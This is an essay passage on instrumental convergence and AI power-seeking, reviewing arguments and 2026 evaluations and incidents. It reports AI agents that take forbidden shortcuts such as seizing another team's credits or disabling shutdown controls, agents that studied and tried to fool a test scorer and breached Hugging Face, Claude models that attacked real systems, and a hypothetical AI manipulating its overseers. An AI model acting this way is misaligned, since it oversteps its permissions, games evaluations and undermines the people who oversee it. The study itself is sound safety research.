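If disempowering people would bring 10^53 extra cubes, the machine leaves them in control only if *W* is greater than 10^53. But if its interest in cubes levels off, so that *N* is replaced by a term that never exceeds 1, any *W* above 1 is enough to rule out a plan that would certainly disempower people. The AI with many interests that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which spends every spare star on cubes, falls into the dangerous case only if none of its other interests restrains it in this way. They are right that having many goals doesn't by itself make an agent safe, but Thorstad is also right that someone still has to explain why the dangerous weights would be likely.

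Tarsney doesn't think the usual examples do this, because they involve very simple systems. Russell's story seems plausible if programmers have to write down a goal such as "cure cancer as quickly as possible" and the machine takes it literally, but language models don't get their goals this way. In what Tarsney calls a language agent, a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and other software carries it out. He cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such agents are easier to align reliably than agents built by reinforcement learning.

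Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He also expects errors like the keys-and-chests one to become rarer as systems learn from more varied material.

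An AI can understand a goal without having it, as a con artist understands honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares expect their cube-making AI to understand ethics without caring about it. GPT-4o could have refused because it cares about patients, because it has learned which answers people approve of, or because it is hiding its aims. We can't tell which from a conversation with nothing at stake. The behaviour of systems that have tools and a task to finish is better evidence.

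One possible answer is that the cube-making AI understands ethics only as a fact about other people, whereas a language model's training shapes both what it knows and how it responds at the same time. If the model also writes an agent's plans, the habits that made it refuse in conversation may well make it leave the tumours out of the plan. That narrows the gap between understanding and motivation but doesn't close it, because developers often later train their models with rewards for completing tasks. Although they no longer write the goal by hand, they still have to write or train something that scores the results, and the Lego problem can recur in that scoring.

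Wider training also can't always distinguish the intended goal from another one. Including a strong crate of another shape is enough to separate "build strong crates" from "build cubes", but "help people" is harder to separate from "help people until you can safely stop", because no trainer can give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and then correct the result. Thorstad could reply that hardly anyone has had such an opportunity either, and we don't assume that most people would take it. How reassuring this is depends on whether learning from human writing gives a machine something like human values, or only the ability to describe them.

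The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad wants an argument strong enough to justify the attention that governments now give these risks. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Both positions are reasonable, because a conclusion can be unproven and still too likely to ignore.

### How much of the chain needs a strict maximiser

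Even an agent with an ordinary, modest goal can have a reason to avoid being switched off. Clark points out that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown reduces what the agent achieves. If there is a 10% chance that people will intervene, and intervention would halve the result, the agent expects to lose 5% of the result. This calculation doesn't depend on counting possible goals, so Gallow's objections don't affect it. But it assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that thought its overseers might know better could prefer to defer to them.

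Clark considers an AI that wants people to flourish. It wouldn't kill people to escape oversight, but it might manipulate the few who could overrule it. If 1,000 overseers act for 8 billion people, their welfare is one part in 8 million of the total the AI cares about. On Clark's assumptions, manipulating them would be worthwhile if it improved the overall result by more than that share, even if it ruined their lives. He adds that we can't predict that the AI would act on this incentive without knowing how strong it is.

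Gathering information requires even less, because a planner can do it without exact probabilities or a consistent ranking of every possible world. Any competent planner checks whether a bridge will hold before crossing it, and one whose project will last for years has reason to ask who might stop it.

Expansion beyond the Earth requires a good deal more. The agent must always want more of at least one thing, care about results thousands or millions of years away, and have no other values that hold it back. It need not be a perfect maximiser, since people without consistent utility functions have built empires.

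The more exotic dangers depend most on strict maximising. Only a strict expected-utility maximiser would turn every star into laboratories for a one-in-10^40 chance of new physics. Only such an agent would multiply its probability of being in a simulation by the number of planets on offer, and so spare the Earth if that probability were 9.2% but destroy it if it were 9.0%. The manipulators in the universal prior can succeed only if the predictor favours the shorter program even when its conclusions look absurd. A less consistent AI might ignore all of these considerations, as most people do, though it could still be fooled by something cruder, such as a photograph in front of its camera.

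An AI that manages a furnace for ten years, with little in its goals except keeping it running, would therefore behave like the cube maximiser in some ways. It would have reason to learn who might close the plant, to keep spare parts and money in reserve, and perhaps to mislead an inspector, but it would have no reason to expand to other planets.

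## What present AI agents have been seen to do

Researchers have given language models smaller jobs than the imaginary furnace manager's and recorded what they do when a rule or a shutdown interferes with the task. Most current AI agents are language agents, in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task. These experiments can show whether instrumental goals appear when nobody has written down a utility function.

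### Talking about shutdown and deception

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. The model being tested replies to each scenario, and another model judges whether the reply contains reasoning of that kind.

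*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the scenarios at several stages of its training. The model learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. If training a model to pursue an objective encourages instrumental goals, they should appear in the final stage. Instrumental reasoning appeared in 25.0% of replies after the examples and 38.2% after the comparisons. It reached 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model.

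The finished model showed no instrumental reasoning in 13 scenarios where the version trained only on examples had shown it, and showed it in 3 where that version had not. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. A larger model from the same family showed a similar drop in instrumental reasoning, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

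The early peak is less certain than the later decline. A second judging model agreed with the first on 88% of the replies at the end but only 55% at the peak, which is little better than chance. A limit on reply length may also explain the decline. Alparslan and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and this model reasons at length before it answers. If the later versions reasoned for longer, some replies may have ended before they reached a plan.

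Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that a reply containing instrumental reasoning doesn't show that the model has the corresponding goal. The scenarios mention shutdown and deception, so the model may just be continuing the story in the way that seems expected.

### Taking a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents' actions rather than their written answers. Its seven tasks resemble ordinary office computing, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or saving the results of a long calculation before the machine shuts down. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the shutdown controls. The prompt never suggests the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools. Ten models tried each task three times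 in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs, and software checked what they had done.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The published comparisons between versions imply these counts:

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut | 4 |
| Forbidden, and someone is watching | 6 |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the prompt adds an existential threat | 3 |
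| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, which helps | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, which doesn't help | 1 |
| Forbidden, but the official procedure can't work | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or about 2%, when the rules clearly forbade it and the official procedure worked. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate to nearly 18%. Emphasising the importance of success made no difference.

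The best evidence about motive comes from comparing the two versions that permit the shortcut. The agents almost never take it in the version where it doesn't help with the task, so they don't seem to want credits or a longer run for their own sake. Omohundro's argument predicts this of an instrumental goal, although here the agents' final goal came from the user and lasted for one short task.

An audit found that in 83 of the 86 cases where agents broke the rules, the agent took a shortcut to finish the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the limits before it acted.

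Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In one blocked task, the agent was still 500 credits short after making every safe saving. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An agent that cared only about finishing would have had no reason to do what GPT-5.5 did.

The prompt affected how often agents took a shortcut that nobody had asked for. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated some of the blocked tasks with the Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. The researchers also describe earlier experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while working on simple mathematics problems. A later analysis by Senthooran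 Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attributed much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A high rate of sabotage in one experiment may therefore reflect the wording of its instructions more than a general wish to survive.

### Forgetting that a goal has a limit

In all of these tasks, the agent only has to finish, not get as much of something as possible. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested directly for runaway optimisation, using long, simplified games based on biology and economics. A player might have to keep a quantity near a healthy level or balance several needs. They report systematic failures in which language models behave like runaway optimisers. A model may play sensibly for some time, then start increasing one quantity without limit, and it usually doesn't recover.

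These models seem to lose track of the limit, whereas the paperclip AI with a target of one million respected the limit but could never be certain it had reached it. The models may just be continuing the pattern of their recent moves rather than maximising, since the record of a long game contains little except similar numbers. Blocking the usual method of raising the quantity would be one way to find out. A maximiser would look for another method, while a model that was only repeating itself probably wouldn't.

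### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three outside researchers wrote after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

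The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, in which they had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to obtain the codes by other means. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any code they had obtained improperly. They spent much of the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

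The attack grew out of that search. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR's later report concludes that understanding the scorer seems to have been the more important motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and the solutions or records for about 30%. An AI classified these motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The two accounts differ in emphasis, but both describe agents trying to pass a test.

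The agents inferred how the scorer worked from a published description, without seeing it, and organised days of work around that inference. They were wrong. OpenAI had not set up any check of their records, so they could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. A machine that gives in to a threat it has only imagined makes a similar mistake, and neither mistake requires anyone to lie to the machine.

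Given what they believed, trying to learn about the scorer made sense. But an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could never learn from its own submission. Some agents agreed to run experiments that might ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. One agent considered a trick that it thought had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task, and decided against it. This is close to the cube maximiser's expected-utility calculation, although the probabilities were guesses.

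Other predictions were much worse. The agents' machines occasionally reset, and several agents tried to predict when the next reset would come. One saw two large waves of resets and assumed later waves would follow at about the same interval. It persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the next wave came much later than predicted.

An agent that pursued only its own score would have had no reason to sacrifice an attempt for the others. METR found agents reasoning about helping their "peers", and one researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Instrumental convergence can explain why the agents sought information and access to more computers, but helping each other seems more like a habit from training.

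Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join in, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be manipulative. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. At least 7% of the records contained small forgeries, which the agents made while testing ways to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found little sign that the agents tried to hide from people.

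For these findings, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and summarise about 1,300 records, because most were extremely long. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. But such guardrails work from outside the model, so they don't show whether the model would try the same thing again. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI called the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

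### Mistaking real companies for a simulation

The agents in a second set of incidents made a more basic mistake, about whether their targets were real. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

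The models were playing a game in which they had to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions stated that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests, they did have access. Each model handled the evidence differently:

| Model | What it concluded about its targets | What it did |
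|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Eventually recognised that they were real | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Suspected it was on the real internet, then decided it was still in a simulation | Continued, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model, one run | Assumed they were simulated, then concluded that one was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers' date was 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged. Presumably most of its training data came from earlier years, so the correct date looked suspicious. It never reconsidered, and when automated security systems began to install its software, it treated them as part of the exercise.

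Here, the suspicion of being in a simulation made a model less careful. It thought that the designers of the exercise wanted an attack and that no real person would be harmed. Anthropic capture relies on the same suspicion to make an AI behave better, so whether it works depends on what the AI thinks the simulators will reward.

Anthropic reports no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the internal research model, which stopped by itself, though only after scanning about 9,000 possible targets and breaking into one company's system. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic says the model took the real systems to be part of the challenge but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also has an interest in how people judge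 its models. It was discussing an independent review with METR when it published the report. It warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of three models.

### Suspecting a test

The instructions for these security exercises stated that the models were taking part in a test, but in the office tasks the models had to work that out themselves. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the agents' visible reasoning and replies for signs that they suspected a test. A broad search flagged 103 of the 1,680 runs, and a closer review found that the agent clearly recognised a possible test in 11 runs, or 0.65% of the total. The agent didn't take the shortcut in ten of those runs, but a Gemini model did in the other.

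One Gemini model reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." An agent that follows the rules for that reason might break them when it thinks nobody is testing it. The 11 cases are a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the search could not cover reasoning that some developers encrypt. If models had silently suspected a test in half of all the runs, and suspicion always prevented the shortcut, the shortcut rate in the other half would be 10.2% instead of 5.1%.

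That calculation assumes that suspicion improves behaviour. The Anthropic incidents show that it can worsen behaviour when a model expects the test to reward an attack. A low rate of visible suspicion therefore makes the results of the office tasks somewhat easier to trust, but hidden suspicion might still have changed them by an unknown amount in either direction.

### How much like a cube maximiser?

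As the cube maximiser would, the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for information before committing themselves, sought access to more computers and tried to predict the behaviour of whoever could reject their work. The agent that set up the main message board also passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, so that the work could continue after its own run ended. The first agent seems to have accepted that another would carry on, which fits Bostrom's view that survival is only a means to an end.

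However, the agents planned over days, and the office tasks were shorter still. Short runs, like short deadlines, may lead agents to break rules in clumsy ways that are easy to see. Researchers may then have few chances to observe the patient cooperation that would make a long-term planner hard to detect.

The minds these agents tried to predict were also close at hand: other agents on the same network, security systems and a scorer described in a paper. Mythos 5 did consider whether its world was real, but only to decide whether an attack would hurt anyone, not to weigh an offer from distant simulators or prepare for rivals in another galaxy.

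Present agents differ most from the cube maximiser in their goals. The cube maximiser would pursue cubes whatever task people gave it. The agents in the office experiments pursued whatever goal they were given, and those in ExploitGym tried to pass a test, though some gave up their own chance to help others. Anthropic's research model abandoned its objective when it realised that its target was real. To find a stable final goal, researchers would have to give the same model many unrelated tasks and show that it kept steering towards the same outcome, even when that outcome didn't help with the task. The office experiments varied the rules and the usefulness of the shortcut, but each task came with its own objective, so they could detect when a model used something as a means to that objective, but not whether it had a lasting goal of its own.
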